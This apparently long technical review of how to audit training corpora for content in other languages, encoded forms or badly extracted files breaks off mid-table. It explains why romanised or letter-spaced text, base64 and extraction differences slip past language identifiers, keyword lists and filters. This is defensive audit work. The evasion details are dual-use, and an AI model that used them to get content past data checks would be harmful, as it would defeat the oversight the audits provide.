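Suppose a physics corpus has a billion lines, 10,000 of which are in Slovak. A language identifier with 99% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would label about 110,000 lines as Slovak, and about 100,000 of those would not be Slovak. The false alarms are a nuisance, but they don't create a blind spot, because nearly all the Slovak lines are among those flagged and a second, slower tool can separate them from the rest.

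An English audit is more likely to miss text that mixes languages. Most language identifiers return one label per line, and if a line is mainly English, that label will usually be English. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested several identifiers on sentences that mix two languages and took the two most probable labels from each. The identifiers almost never named both languages. The best result for any pair was 16%, for Basque and Spanish. About half the time they named only one of the two, with a strong bias toward dominant languages such as English.

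*MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) narrows this gap with a model that labels every token separately. On mixed texts covering 11 language pairs, it labelled about 93% of tokens correctly on average, compared with 72% for the best earlier tool. An auditor could use it to find Spanish remarks in English lecture notes, for example. The pairs were mostly European languages with English, so the result may not hold for pairs such as Hausa and English.

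Language identifiers often fail on romanised text because they rely heavily on script. In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) rewrote Russian, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Serbian and Macedonian sentences in Latin letters and tested four widely used identifiers on them. Scores on the original sentences were almost perfect. On the romanised versions, fastText, GlotLID and OpenLID scored zero for all five languages. Google's GCLD3 still reached an F1 score of 0.76 on Russian and 0.68 on Bulgarian with English-style transliteration, but failed on Serbian and Macedonian. People often type Russian or Hindi in Latin letters in chats and forums, where they are also likely to talk about themselves.

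Putting spaces between letters, l i k e t h i s, was nearly as effective. Three of the four identifiers scored zero and fastText scored 0.12. The spacing would also defeat most keyword lists. Caswell and colleagues had found the same problem in real web text, where most of what their identifier labelled as Chechen was Russian with spaces between the letters.

Closely related languages are hard to separate because some sentences belong to both. "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") is correct in both Czech and Slovak, so no single label for it can be right. OpenLID labelled sentences like this Czech 91% of the time, while fastText labelled them Slovak more often than Czech.

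Many of these mistakes don't matter in an audit of an English corpus. If a tool labels Slovak as Czech, or romanised Russian as Croatian, the line still counts as foreign and the auditor can look at it. The harmful errors are labelling foreign lines as English and giving them scores so low that the auditor ignores them. Tichý and Libovický do not report which wrong labels the romanised sentences received, so their zeros don't show how much of that text an English audit would miss.

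Some evidence shows which languages can be misidentified as English. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used an older identifier to remove stray English lines from the volunteers' work, but had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Southern Sotho and Shona because it mistook too many lines in those languages for English. An English keyword list might still catch some human-related content in Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, but it would catch very little in Shona.

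An auditor could avoid most of these errors by keeping only lines confidently identified as English, but would also lose a lot of good text. Kreutzer and colleagues tried a strict filter like this on translated sentence pairs, requiring the correct language on both sides. In the worst corpora it raised median precision from 14% to 44%, but it discarded 77.5% of the good pairs. A mathematics corpus might lose even more, because a line of equations has no language to identify.

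### An agent's audit of a Slovak corpus

The methods above look for defects named in advance. In the audit of Slovak FineWeb2 described earlier, Šuppa and colleagues instead asked an AI agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, to find how the corpus differed from its description. They did not name any particular defect or neighbouring language in the instructions. The agent could query fields such as host, date and language score for all 26.5 million documents, but could read at most 300 documents per run. For each defect, it had to write a rule that selected the affected documents and measure how many there were.

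Three runs, costing $2.21 to $2.84 each, produced the seven findings. All three found the content farm, whose 1,408,437 documents made up 5.32% of the corpus. Because its pages were long, it supplied 12.3% of all the words. It was almost absent before 2022 but made up 38.7% of one crawl in 2023.

Somewhat stricter filters in the pipeline would not have caught the farm. The farm's average language score was 0.98, and none of its pages came near the threshold for duplicates. Three additional language identifiers all labelled 87% of the pages as Slovak. Šuppa and colleagues tried much tighter limits on all of these measures, and 86.6% of the farm still passed. The text was in Slovak, or close enough to look like it, so language identification gave no grounds for removing it.

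Two other findings were about Czech text labeled as Slovak. One rule selected the 44,251 documents that all three additional identifiers classified as Czech. The agent traced many of them to Slovak online shops that had copied Czech product descriptions. The remaining findings were three overlapping groups of pornographic spam and a supposed machine-translation farm.

A native speaker then labelled documents without knowing where they came from, and judged 74% of the sampled farm pages defective, as well as 53% to 100% of the documents behind five other findings. The rate for the supposed translation farm was 7%, about the same as for random documents, so the labels supported six of the seven findings. The individual percentages are rough because each finding had 12 to 21 labelled documents.

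All the rules together run on the full corpus in 0.7 seconds, whereas having the same model classify every document would cost between about $12,000 and $90,000 per pass. The comparison slightly favors the rules, because they rely on language labels, profanity counts and other data that earlier programs had already computed. The developers could run the rules again on every new crawl and would notice if the farm came back.

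The agent was no better at finding defects than much simpler methods. Šuppa and colleagues also gave the same model 300 documents at a time, with no tools, and asked what was wrong with them. From the documents with the lowest language scores, the model produced four rules that the labels supported, for $1.03, while the agent's runs produced two or three each. A random sample was enough to reveal the content farm, since 300 random documents would include about 16 of its pages. The agent was more useful for measuring each defect across the whole corpus and explaining how it had got past the filters.

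An outside test gives a rough idea of the Czech rule's recall, which the native speaker's labels could not measure. Tichý and Libovický's collection includes 491 sentences that are correct only in Czech and 36 correct only in Slovak. Šuppa and colleagues report that all three identifiers chose Czech for 257 of these 527 sentences, and were right about 256. That is a precision of 99.6% but a recall of only 52%, so the rule missed about half of the Czech sentences. The sentences are short and deliberately difficult, so recall on whole documents is probably higher.

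The agent was looking for text that was junk or not Slovak, so it would not have counted well-written Slovak pages about people as defects. An auditor could change the instructions, but such pages may have less in common than pages from a single spam operation, which would make it harder to write a rule based on hosts and scores.

### Token statistics in Chinese corpora

Another approach looks for phrases that occur unusually often. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) train a tokenizer on a small sample of a corpus and examine the tokens it learns. They use byte-pair encoding (BPE), the usual method for building a language model's vocabulary.

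BPE starts by treating every character as a separate token. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and counts again. For example, if 司机 ("driver") occurs 1,000 times in a corpus and no other pair is more common, BPE first merges 司 and 机 into 司机. If 300 of these follow 老 ("old"), BPE merges 老 and 司机 into 老司机 once that is the most frequent pair left. The process stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, such as 150,000 tokens. Any long token in the final vocabulary must therefore be a string that occurs many times in the corpus.

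Zhang and colleagues count how often each token occurs, search the internet for it, and have a language model use the results to assign it to one of six categories. The categories are normal content, adult content, online gambling, online gaming, online video, and "anomalous", which mostly means odd fragments. The model agreed with expert labels on 97.3% of test tokens. They count every token outside the normal category as "pollution", including the names of popular video games.

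The search step matters because many of the phrases look innocent. 老司机 literally means "old driver", but on Chinese websites it often refers to someone who knows where to find pornography and shares it. A keyword list translated from English would include the Chinese for "pornography" but would be unlikely to include "old driver". Similarly, 菲律宾 ("Philippines") and 申博 ("apply for a PhD") are harmless separately, but together they form the name of a gambling brand. The method can also misclassify harmless text, because it gives each token one category regardless of context, and 老司机 can simply mean an experienced driver.

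Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 11 open Chinese corpora and to one Common Crawl snapshot from each year between 2021 and 2026. Some of the results are below.

| Chinese text from | All pollution | Adult content | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| WuDao | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| HPLT | 4.95% | 1.95% | 1.61% |
| mC4 | 25.41% | 0.31% | 23.17% |
| OSCAR | 83.38% | 76.10% | 0.56% |
| Common Crawl, 2024 | 34.83% | 28.01% | 1.48% |
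| Common Crawl, 2026 | 79.52% | 68.72% | 0.21% |

These figures are shares of tokens with at least three Chinese characters, so they probably overstate how much of the text is spam. Most Chinese words have only one or two characters. Spam repeats fixed phrases, which BPE turns into long tokens, while ordinary writing is more varied and mostly breaks into short ones. If long tokens made up 5% of a corpus and 80% of them came from spam, for example, long spam tokens would make up only 4% of the corpus. The percentages are more useful for comparing corpora than for estimating how much spam each one contains.

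The differences between corpora are large enough to be informative. OSCAR is close to raw web text, while the developers of WuDao cleaned theirs with fixed rules. When Kreutzer and colleagues' volunteers read an older release of OSCAR, they judged 99% of its sentences to be in the right language, weighting each language by its size. Readers can infer little about content from such a check, because a page of pornographic search terms in Chinese would still count as Chinese.

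Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that a fixed list of Chinese keywords would quickly become outdated. Of the 106,671 polluted tokens they found in the 11 corpora, 96% appeared in only one corpus. The vocabulary of adult content changed quickly too. Only about 20% of the adult tokens found in either of two successive years of Common Crawl appeared in both.

Sampling makes the method practical. In one test, using 0.25% of the data made the analysis 148 times faster and changed the category shares by only about 4% in relative terms. But training the tokenizer on the sample produced only 77% of the tokens that training on the full data did. Most of the missing tokens were presumably rare, so losing them matters little when measuring spam but a lot when looking for a few thousand unusual pages.

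The idea came from a discovery about GPT-4o. In May 2024, soon after OpenAI released the model, the journalist Zeyi Yang reported in *MIT Technology Review* that many of the longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary were phrases from pornography and gambling spam. OpenAI had not published the training data, but anyone could inspect the vocabulary. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), a follow-up by some of the researchers behind the 2026 audit, classified more than 40% of the long Chinese tokens in the GPT vocabulary as pornography or gambling. This figure is a share of vocabulary entries, so it is not comparable with the percentages in the table, which measure how often tokens occur.

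The 2025 paper also uses the position of tokens in the vocabulary to estimate how common certain pages were in the training data. The estimate for pages related to one Japanese adult-film actress is about 0.5%. An outsider can learn something about a secret corpus from the tokenizer's vocabulary alone, but the inference is indirect because a developer can train the tokenizer and the model on different data.

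The method works less well in English. Tokenizers normally do not merge across spaces, so English spam yields single words such as "casino" rather than whole phrases. When Zhang and colleagues trained one tokenizer on Chinese web text and another on English, they counted 76,404 polluted tokens in the first and 413 in the second. They warn that the lower count does not mean English pages contain less spam, and that an English audit would have to look for phrases or sentences.

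### What each method would find

An invented example shows how the methods differ. Suppose someone has collected ten million web pages as an English mathematics corpus, and that it contains

- 500,000 pages of Chinese gambling spam,
- 2,000 Polish forum pages on which pupils complain about their teachers,
- 2,000 pages of Russian chat in Latin letters, and
- 2,000 English pages with a Spanish anecdote in the middle of a paragraph.

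A person who reads 300 random pages will see about 15 pages of gambling spam and recognise it without knowing Chinese. The other three groups together make up only 0.06% of the corpus, so the reader has about a one in six chance of seeing a page from any of them.

Token statistics would also reveal the spam, and would identify it as gambling even if the phrases looked innocent. They would not help with the smaller groups, because a 0.25% sample would contain about five pages from each, far too few for their phrases to become tokens.

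Language identification on every line would find the spam and nearly all the Polish pages, along with some false alarms. It might assign the Russian chat the wrong language or a score too low to count. It would probably label the paragraphs with Spanish anecdotes as English. A tool that labels each token could find the anecdotes, but this would require running a larger model over the whole corpus.

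To find such pages, an agent would depend on what they have in common. If the Russian chat all came from one forum, the agent could notice a host with unusually low language scores, read a few pages and write a rule for the rest. The Spanish anecdotes come from 2,000 unrelated sites, so no rule about hosts would select them. In the Slovak audit, all seven rules used only metadata, not the text itself.

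The auditor would do best to combine the methods, using language scores to decide what to read. The Slovak results support this, since the 300 documents with the lowest scores revealed more kinds of defect than 300 random ones. Sampling the lines labelled as English would also help, because nothing else would show how many of them are in other languages.

None of these counts shows whether a foreign-language page is about people. The auditor needs a translation or a multilingual classifier to determine that, but only for the pages already identified as foreign-language. If those pages made up 1% of the corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered, translating them would take about 600 GPU hours.

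## Scans for encoded text

Multilingual tools do not help with base64 and other encodings, but an auditor can decode the text and read the result, or search for keywords in their encoded form. Developers of code corpora mostly delete files that contain a lot of encoded data instead of doing either.

### Base64 by hand

A computer stores text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Early e-mail systems could reliably carry only unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation, so programmers needed a way to send everything else using only those characters. Base64 is one such method, and it uses 64 of them. Capital letters stand for the numbers 0 to 25, small letters for 26 to 51, digits for 52 to 61, and "+" and "/" for 62 and 63.

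A byte has eight bits (binary digits), and a base64 character carries six. Three bytes and four characters both come to 24 bits, so base64 turns every three bytes into four characters. The word "man" works out like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Bytes for m, a, n | 109, 97, 110 |
| In binary | 01101101 01100001 01101110 |
| Regrouped in sixes | 011011 010110 000101 101110 |
| As numbers | 27, 22, 5, 46 |
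| As base64 characters | `bWFu` |

A space in front of the word moves every letter along by one byte. The first three bytes are now the space, "m" and "a", which become `IG1h`. The leftover "n" becomes `bg==`, with equals signs to fill up the group of four. So " man" is `IG1hbg==`, and a search for `bWFu` would not find it. With two characters in front, "a man" is `YSBtYW4=`. With three, the groups line up again, and "is man" ends in `bWFu`.

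Every keyword therefore has three encoded forms. The characters at either end of a form may mix bits from the keyword with bits from its neighbours, so a search has to leave those characters out. For "people", the three search strings are `cGVvcGxl`, `Blb3BsZ` and `wZW9wbG`. YARA, a file-searching program popular with malware analysts, can generate these strings automatically. The developers of YARA-X, a newer version, point out that any base64 text containing the keyword must contain one of the three. The exception is when a line break splits the string. E-mail programs usually start a new line after 76 characters, which would split about one in twelve occurrences of "people", so an auditor should delete the line breaks first.

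YARA's base64 searches are cruder than its ordinary ones because they can't ignore case or match only whole words. Finding "People" as well as "people" takes two more strings, `UGVvcGxl` and `QZW9wbG`, and a search for "man" also matches "command" and "manifold". Short keywords can turn up by chance too. Two of the three strings for "man" are only three characters long (`1hb` and `tYW`), and a given three-character string appears about once in every 262,000 characters of random base64. A megabyte of encoded photographs, which is close to random, would produce about eight false matches for "man". The longer strings for "people" would almost never appear by chance.

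### Other encodings and how they get into a corpus

Hexadecimal writes each byte as two digits from 0 to 9 and a to f, so "man" is `6d616e`. A keyword search for English words misses text in hexadecimal, just as it misses text in base64, but hexadecimal is easier to search because each letter has the same two digits in any position.

Percent-encoding and Unicode escapes leave English letters unchanged but rewrite other scripts. Web addresses use percent-encoding, in which a space becomes `%20` and the Russian letter ч becomes `%D1%87`. Unicode escapes are common in program code and in JSON, a text format for structured data, where the same letter becomes `\u0447`. An English keyword list still works on English text in either encoding. Encoded Russian text contains no Cyrillic letters, so a search for Cyrillic finds nothing and a language identifier gets almost no usable input.

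Compression shortens data by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. Programmers often encode the compressed bytes in base64 to store them in a text file. No search string for "people" will find the word in the result, so the auditor has to decode the base64 and decompress the data before searching.

Most encoded data gets into a corpus for ordinary reasons. Web designers embed small images in a page as base64. Jupyter notebooks, which combine code with its results, store their charts the same way. By default, Python's standard JSON library turns every non-English letter into a Unicode escape. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists inline images and non-English characters in headers as legitimate uses of base64 in e-mail, but also reports base64 in 31.2% of the 386 phishing e-mails examined. Much of this data is pictures, and a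 text decoder can't recover the words in them. But a mailing-list archive can also contain whole messages in base64, particularly in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

### The StarCoder2 filter

One of the best-documented filters for encoded data comes from Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, the report on a family of models for writing code. They collected source code in 619 programming languages and searched each file for three patterns:

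| Encoding | Shortest match | Content of the shortest match |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 64 characters in a row | 48 bytes |
| Hexadecimal | 8 two-digit numbers in a row | 8 bytes |
| Unicode escapes | 8 escapes in a row | 8 letters |

The filter removes a file only if a single match is longer than 1,024 characters or the matches together make up more than half of the file.

The sentence "My sister cried all night after the exam." takes 56 characters in base64, so the filter wouldn't match it. Longer passages match the pattern, but the filter can still keep them. In base64, 1,024 characters hold 768 bytes, or nearly 130 words of English. A test file of 100,000 characters could contain 40 encoded letters of 900 characters each, about 4,500 words in all, and the filter would keep it because the letters take up only 36% of the file.

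For Unicode escapes, the limits have different effects in different languages. The Russian word for "person", человек, has seven letters and becomes seven escapes:

`\u0447\u0435\u043b\u043e\u0432\u0435\u043a`

That is one too few for a match, and the space after the word ends the run. Longer words match, but none comes near the 171 letters needed for a match of 1,024 characters. Russian prose can therefore trigger the filter only if words of eight or more letters fill over half of the file. Legal Russian might reach that, but chat messages probably wouldn't. Chinese has no spaces between words, and JSON software escapes Chinese punctuation along with the characters. A Chinese paragraph of 171 characters with no digits or Latin letters would therefore be a single match, long enough to remove the file.

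Another StarCoder2 rule removes some of the Russian by accident. Lozhkov and colleagues removed files in which less than 25% of the characters are letters, with exceptions for two assembly languages. In the escaped form of человек, 10 of the 42 characters are letters, or 24%, so a file of only escaped Russian would probably fail this test. The same text would pass in a JSON file with English field names or a program with English comments, because the English raises the share of letters.

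Lozhkov and colleagues wanted to remove low-quality training data, and the limits are sensible for that purpose, since a few hundred bytes of base64 do little harm in a good program. But those bytes matter to an auditor looking for human-related content, because they can hold a short letter.

### Exclusion rules in other code corpora

*OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes similar rules for another code corpus. The first removes a file if more than 40% of the characters in its text strings belong to words of more than 20 characters, because such strings are often base64, web addresses or hashes (short codes that programs compute from files to identify them). The second removes files with more than 40% hexadecimal characters. The developers adjusted both limits slightly for some programming languages. The first rule counts much shorter strings than the StarCoder2 filter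 does, since 21 characters of base64 hold only about 15 bytes. But it also depends on a proportion, so a letter encoded in base64 would stay in the corpus if the rest of a long program was full of ordinary messages.

Excluding whole file types is simpler. *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, leaves csv files (plain-text tables), JSON files and SVG files (descriptions of drawings) out of its code. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Common Corpus*, ran the StarCoder2 filters, and then removed files in which at least 75% of the characters are digits.

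Dropping JSON files removes one of the main sources of Unicode escapes, but these rules do not remove JSON inside web pages and JavaScript programs. They also apply only to the code in each corpus. Code makes up 283 billion of the about two trillion tokens in Common Corpus, so the rules would miss a base64 message in any of its other collections.

The rules also remove some data worth keeping. A corpus of physical science needs tables of measurements, and many of those are CSV files. A table can pass or fail the 75% rule depending on how its numbers are formatted. In "0.0123,4.5567", 10 of the 13 characters are digits, or 77%, while in "12.5, 13.1" only 60% are. The StarCoder2 pattern for base64 also matches any long run of letters or digits, so a file would be removed for containing a DNA sequence of 1,500 letters or the first 2,000 digits of π.

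An advantage of deletion is that the auditor doesn't need to understand what the file contains. Dropping csv files would remove the lift log from the earlier example and tables of numbers written by a language model, which can pass on some of that model's traits to another model. But both would stay in the corpus if someone had pasted them into a page of documentation.

### Decoding before searching

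In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the landing pages of about ten million websites for passwords that programs use to access online services. They also searched the scripts and other files that each page loads. Their software tries to decode base64 and percent-encoding before it searches, so it can find passwords that a plain text search would miss.

An audit for human-related content could work in much the same way:

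1. Find every string that could be encoded data.
2. Decode it and check whether the result is text, an image, compressed data or nonsense.
3. If the result is compressed or contains another encoded string, decode again.
4. Run language identification, the keyword list and the topic classifier on any text that comes out.
5. Delete the encoded passage, or the whole document if the rest is suspect too.

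Decoding each string and checking whether the result is readable text lets an auditor delete an old e-mail that a programmer pasted into a numerical library and keep the rest of the library. The check also works on short strings. Any 20 characters from the base64 alphabet, such as a long variable name, decode to something, but the result is usually nonsense. If the string is random, the chance that all 15 decoded bytes are ordinary English letters, digits or punctuation is about one in three million. An auditor can therefore check strings far shorter than 64 characters without getting many false alarms. For Russian or Chinese, the check has to accept more kinds of bytes, so it is somewhat less strict.

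Nested encodings make the work harder. The drawing program draw.io, for example, has stored diagrams by percent-encoding the text, compressing it and writing the result in base64. An auditor who decodes only the base64 gets compressed bytes. The auditor has to decide how many layers to undo and how much data to decompress, since a small file can expand enormously. If a base64 string has lost its beginning, the auditor has to try four starting points, because base64 decodes properly only in groups of four characters.

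Demir and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed passwords that were encoded, encrypted or assembled from pieces by a script. They do not report how many passwords they found only by decoding, so the study does not show how much decoding adds.

A loose pattern can produce many false matches. In the study, the software flagged about two million possible passwords, of which 1,748 were valid. Around 1.9 million of the candidates came from the pattern for the code-sharing site GitHub, which accepts any 40 hexadecimal characters and so also matches tracking numbers and file hashes. Only 119 of the GitHub candidates were valid. The messaging service Telegram uses a much more distinctive format, and 186 of its 219 candidates were valid.

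Demir and colleagues could check whether each candidate worked by testing it with the service, but no service can confirm that a decoded passage is about a person. A topic classifier can at least sort the passages before anyone reads them. It is harder to decide what to do with strings that decode to nothing recognisable. Deleting them all would be safest, but some plotting software stores data points in base64, and those may be measurements that a science corpus needs.

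With help from Wikimedia Deutschland, Langlais and colleagues converted Wikidata, a database of facts, from codes into words for Common Corpus. The entry "Q41309 — P:27 — Q171150", for example, became "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". A keyword list would find nothing in the coded version, and a model without a key to the codes could learn very little from it about Liszt.

### The missing count

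There seems to be no published count of how much readable prose a typical corpus contains in encoded form. The filters described above measure how much of a file looks encoded, but their developers did not report what the data contained once decoded.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a study of why some tasks are harder than others for language models, comes closest to such a scan. The researchers searched C4, a large web corpus, for text written in shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. They looked for common words in their shifted form, but these are often real words or strings that appear in text for other reasons. For example, "stop" with every letter moved back by one is "rsno", which is also the abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. There were far more false matches than the researchers could check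 by hand, so they counted phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13" instead. That search also returned pages about a gene called ROT2, which they had to discard.

That count shows how often people discuss each cipher, not how much text they have written in it. Base64 should be easier to count, because a long string is very unlikely to decode to English by accident. An auditor could take a random sample of documents, decode every string that looks like Base64 and have a language model read the result. Unfamiliar encodings would need another method. Huang and colleagues looked for bad data by having a language model predict the text of sampled files, then reading the files it predicted best and worst. Encoded text would often be among the worst predicted, whatever the encoding.

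### How well models read encoded text

Encoded prose is a blind spot only if a model can learn from it. Current models can read some encodings. In a control test in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026), three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) each recovered at least 86 of 87 messages in base64 and 53 of 56 in hexadecimal.

*Base64Bench*, a test from 2025, covers somewhat older models in more detail. Models had to convert 1,700 texts into base64 and back without tools or written reasoning. The texts were of 34 kinds, from common words to long strings of random characters. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, converted texts perfectly 75.9% of the time and was at least 95% correct 91.6% of the time. It decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters perfectly. It could hardly have seen those strings before, so it must have learned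 something general about how base64 works. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, converted some common words and little else, which suggests that it mostly remembered frequent strings. Ordinary prose is among the easier kinds of text, so the overall scores probably understate how well these models could read encoded prose.

Models are much worse at encodings that are rare on the web. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, gave seven models the same 501 texts in nine ciphers and codes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet perfectly decoded 96% of the texts in Morse code and 98% of those with each letter shifted by three. It decoded none of the texts in Bacon's cipher, which replaces each letter with a fixed group of five As and Bs. A person with the right table could read either Morse or Bacon's cipher without a secret key. Maskey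 and colleagues conclude that models can decode only the methods that occur in their pretraining data. They did not measure how often each method occurs there, and Bacon's cipher may also be harder because it makes a text five times as long.

Shift ciphers allow a fairer test of whether exposure matters, since a shift of 13 is no harder to compute than a shift of 12. In *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded a shift of 13 far better than shifts of 12 or 14, and shifts of 1 and 3 better than a shift of 2. People often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers online. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 overall but showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that exposure matters, at least for models of that period.

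All these models were trained on a large part of the web, including explanations of base64 and many examples of encoded text alongside the original. A corpus of only mathematics or physics might contain a few encoded e-mails and no explanation. A model that never learns the encoding will learn little from those e-mails except which characters tend to follow which. Adding source code to the corpus would supply such examples, because programmers test base64 software with pairs of plain and encoded text.

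A model could also learn from encoded text without being able to decode it, just as it can learn from Slovak without a dictionary. Work by Anthropic researchers, published in 2023 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, gives a small hint of this. They broke down the internal activity of a very small, single-layer language model into features, patterns that each respond to a certain kind of text. Three features responded to base64. One responded more to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 that decodes to ordinary text. The model therefore distinguished encoded text from other encoded data, though this is a long way from knowing what the text says.

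The third feature responded strongly to `ICAgICAg`, which is six spaces in base64 and was a single token in the model's vocabulary. A long string usually gets its own token because it is frequent, so the data used to build that vocabulary probably contained a lot of encoded text with long runs of spaces, such as indented program code.

A developer can test whether a finished model learned anything from encoded prose by comparing how well it predicts two sets of base64 strings that were not in the corpus. One set encodes ordinary English sentences, and the other encodes the same sentences with their words in random order. If the model predicts the first set no better than the second, it has probably learned little from encoded text beyond common words and letter patterns. If it predicts the first set clearly better, the auditor has a good reason to decode the corpus.

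## Comparisons of text extraction from web pages, documents and images

An auditor can decode a base64 passage only if the extracted text still contains it. Extraction programs differ in which parts of a page they keep. If the auditor uses one program and the developer trains a model on the output of another, or on pictures of the pages, the auditor may search text that differs a good deal from the training data.

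Differences in extraction are dangerous when the model gets text that the auditor does not. The reverse wastes some time but does little harm.

### One article through two extractors

Suppose a physics corpus includes a PDF of an article about vibrations in an old laboratory building. It contains

- a photograph of a pump, with a taped note that reads "Marta is not speaking to Tomas",
- a scanned table from a 1974 notebook, with readings and remarks such as "observer asleep",
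- a footnote explaining that readings stopped in March because the second author broke her leg, and
- a caption, "The pump and its mounting".

The auditor uses a parser, which copies the text stored inside the PDF. The developer uses optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of each page into text.

| Part of the article | Auditor's text (parser) | Model's text (OCR) |
|---|---|---|
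| Note in the photograph | Nothing | All the words |
| Scanned table | Nothing | Readings and remarks, some in the wrong row |
| Footnote | All the words | Nothing, because the software mistook it for a page footer |
| Caption | All the words | All the words |

The auditor flags the broken leg, which the model never trains on, and misses the quarrel and the sleeping observer. If the developer trains on the page images instead, the training data includes all four parts and any people pictured next to the pump.

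A single corpus can mix both methods. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a corpus of about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million PDFs. For each complete PDF, a small classifier examined up to eight pages and sent the file to a parser if it had usable text, or to an OCR model if it was a scan. The parser also extracted labels from charts, and Hugging Face kept only those in which more than 80% of the characters were letters. That rule would keep the label "Tomas kicked the table" but delete "Tomas kicked the table, 14:05". An auditor would be unlikely to guess this rule without the developer's code or the finished text.

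### Web pages

*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran three popular extractors on the same Common Crawl pages, then applied the same filters to each set of results. The filters came from DCLM, the corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used. Of the pages that passed the filters in at least one version, 61% passed in only one.

The other two extractors may have captured text from those pages that later steps removed. The filters kept only about the top 11% of pages by quality score, so a small change in the extracted text could move a page across the cut-off. Removing duplicates separately from each version may also have left different copies of the same page. But an auditor who read only one version would still miss many of the pages in another. In one comparison, the version made with resiliparse, DCLM's usual extractor, had 193 billion tokens, and all three versions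 together had 283 billion. Nearly a third of the combined text therefore came from pages that the resiliparse version lacked.

The extractors also treat tables differently. Li and colleagues collected pages with data tables, extracted them in three ways, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version mixed with ordinary web text. They tested the models on questions about Wikipedia tables.

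| Extractor | What it does to tables | Score |
|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | Separates columns with spaces, but sometimes merges them | 11.9% |
| trafilatura | Marks rows and columns, but sometimes loses the contents of cells | 3.7% |
| jusText | Usually removes the whole table | 1.6% |

A model trained without the extra pages scored 1.1%, although it had trained on twice as much text. The pages therefore helped little once jusText had processed them. Each score comes from a single model, but the gap between resiliparse and the others is large. An auditor who used jusText would see almost none of the tables that the resiliparse model learned from.

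The effect on code was smaller. jusText often removed code blocks, and trafilatura lost line breaks and indentation. When the team added pages with code to the last stage of a model's training, the model's average score on programming problems was 25.0% with resiliparse, 24.0% with trafilatura and 21.4% with jusText, compared with 22.5% without the pages. For models trained from scratch, adding the pages did not improve the score with any of the three extractors. Programmers sometimes complain about colleagues in comments, so an auditor should not assume that code blocks contain only instructions for a computer.

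An extractor's settings matter as well as the choice of program. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a corpus of German academic web pages, reports using trafilatura with readers' comments switched off and dropping any page that yielded 300 characters or fewer. Failed extraction and the length rule together removed 58% of 1.88 billion saved pages. Leaving out comments probably removes a lot of human-related content, so an audit of this corpus would be weak evidence about the same websites extracted with comments switched on.

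Damage to a table can also make it harder to recognise. Hugging Face found that tables from its parser often had misaligned columns or missing headings. Suppose a table has the headings "Patient", "Age", "Smoker" and "Blood pressure". If the extractor loses the headings, a row might read "17 54 1 148". A keyword search would miss that row, though a model could still learn how the numbers are related.

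### PDFs that the crawl cuts short

Common Crawl saves only the beginning of a large file. Until March 2025 the limit was 1 MiB, or about a million bytes, and it is now 5 MiB. This is enough for most web pages but not for a long PDF with pictures. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured the loss on 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl. Another project had downloaded complete copies of the PDFs that the crawl cut short. These were 23% of the documents and held 63% of the text.

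Foppiano then cut the complete files at 1 MiB again and ran two parsers on them. PyMuPDF recovered 11.4% of their text and PDFium 1.4%. Anyone using the crawl would therefore lose between 55% and 62% of all the text in the collection. Files over the new limit would still hold 30% of the text, and the parsers would recover little of it.

PyMuPDF opened 98.9% of the damaged files without an error but got no text from 72.4% of them. An auditor who counted only error messages would think the software had read nearly every file, but counting the files with empty output would reveal the loss.

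Text missing from Common Crawl's copies becomes a blind spot if the developer downloads the complete files. Hugging Face tried this for 303 million PDFs and obtained 137 million usable files. An auditor who searched Common Crawl's copies of those files would miss most of their text. Downloading the files again would not recover all of it, because some links will have died by then, so the auditor needs the developer's own copies.

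In Foppiano's figures, PDFs of more than 50 pages were 5% of the documents but held 54% of the text. An auditor who sampled 300 PDFs at random would get only about 15 of them. Sampling passages would be better, because longer documents would have more chances of selection. The Olmo developers read only the first page of PDFs when looking for personal information, which would cover less than 2% of the pages in any of these long documents.

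### Office files

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files contain text in many places besides the main page. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Penghui Li (2026) put a unique marker in each of these places and ran ten widely used extractors to see which markers came out. For each of 12 kinds of text that a reader can see, at least one extractor dropped the marker, and for each of 19 kinds that Office programs do not normally show, at least one kept it.

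Two of the extractors for Word files, python-docx and unstructured, dropped headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. With PowerPoint files, extractors more often kept too much text than too little. For example, markitdown output speaker notes, hidden slides and the descriptions attached to pictures. Penghui Li then counted how often such text occurs in 2,229 real files, many of them from government sources.

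| File type | Part | Files that contain it | Visible to an ordinary reader |
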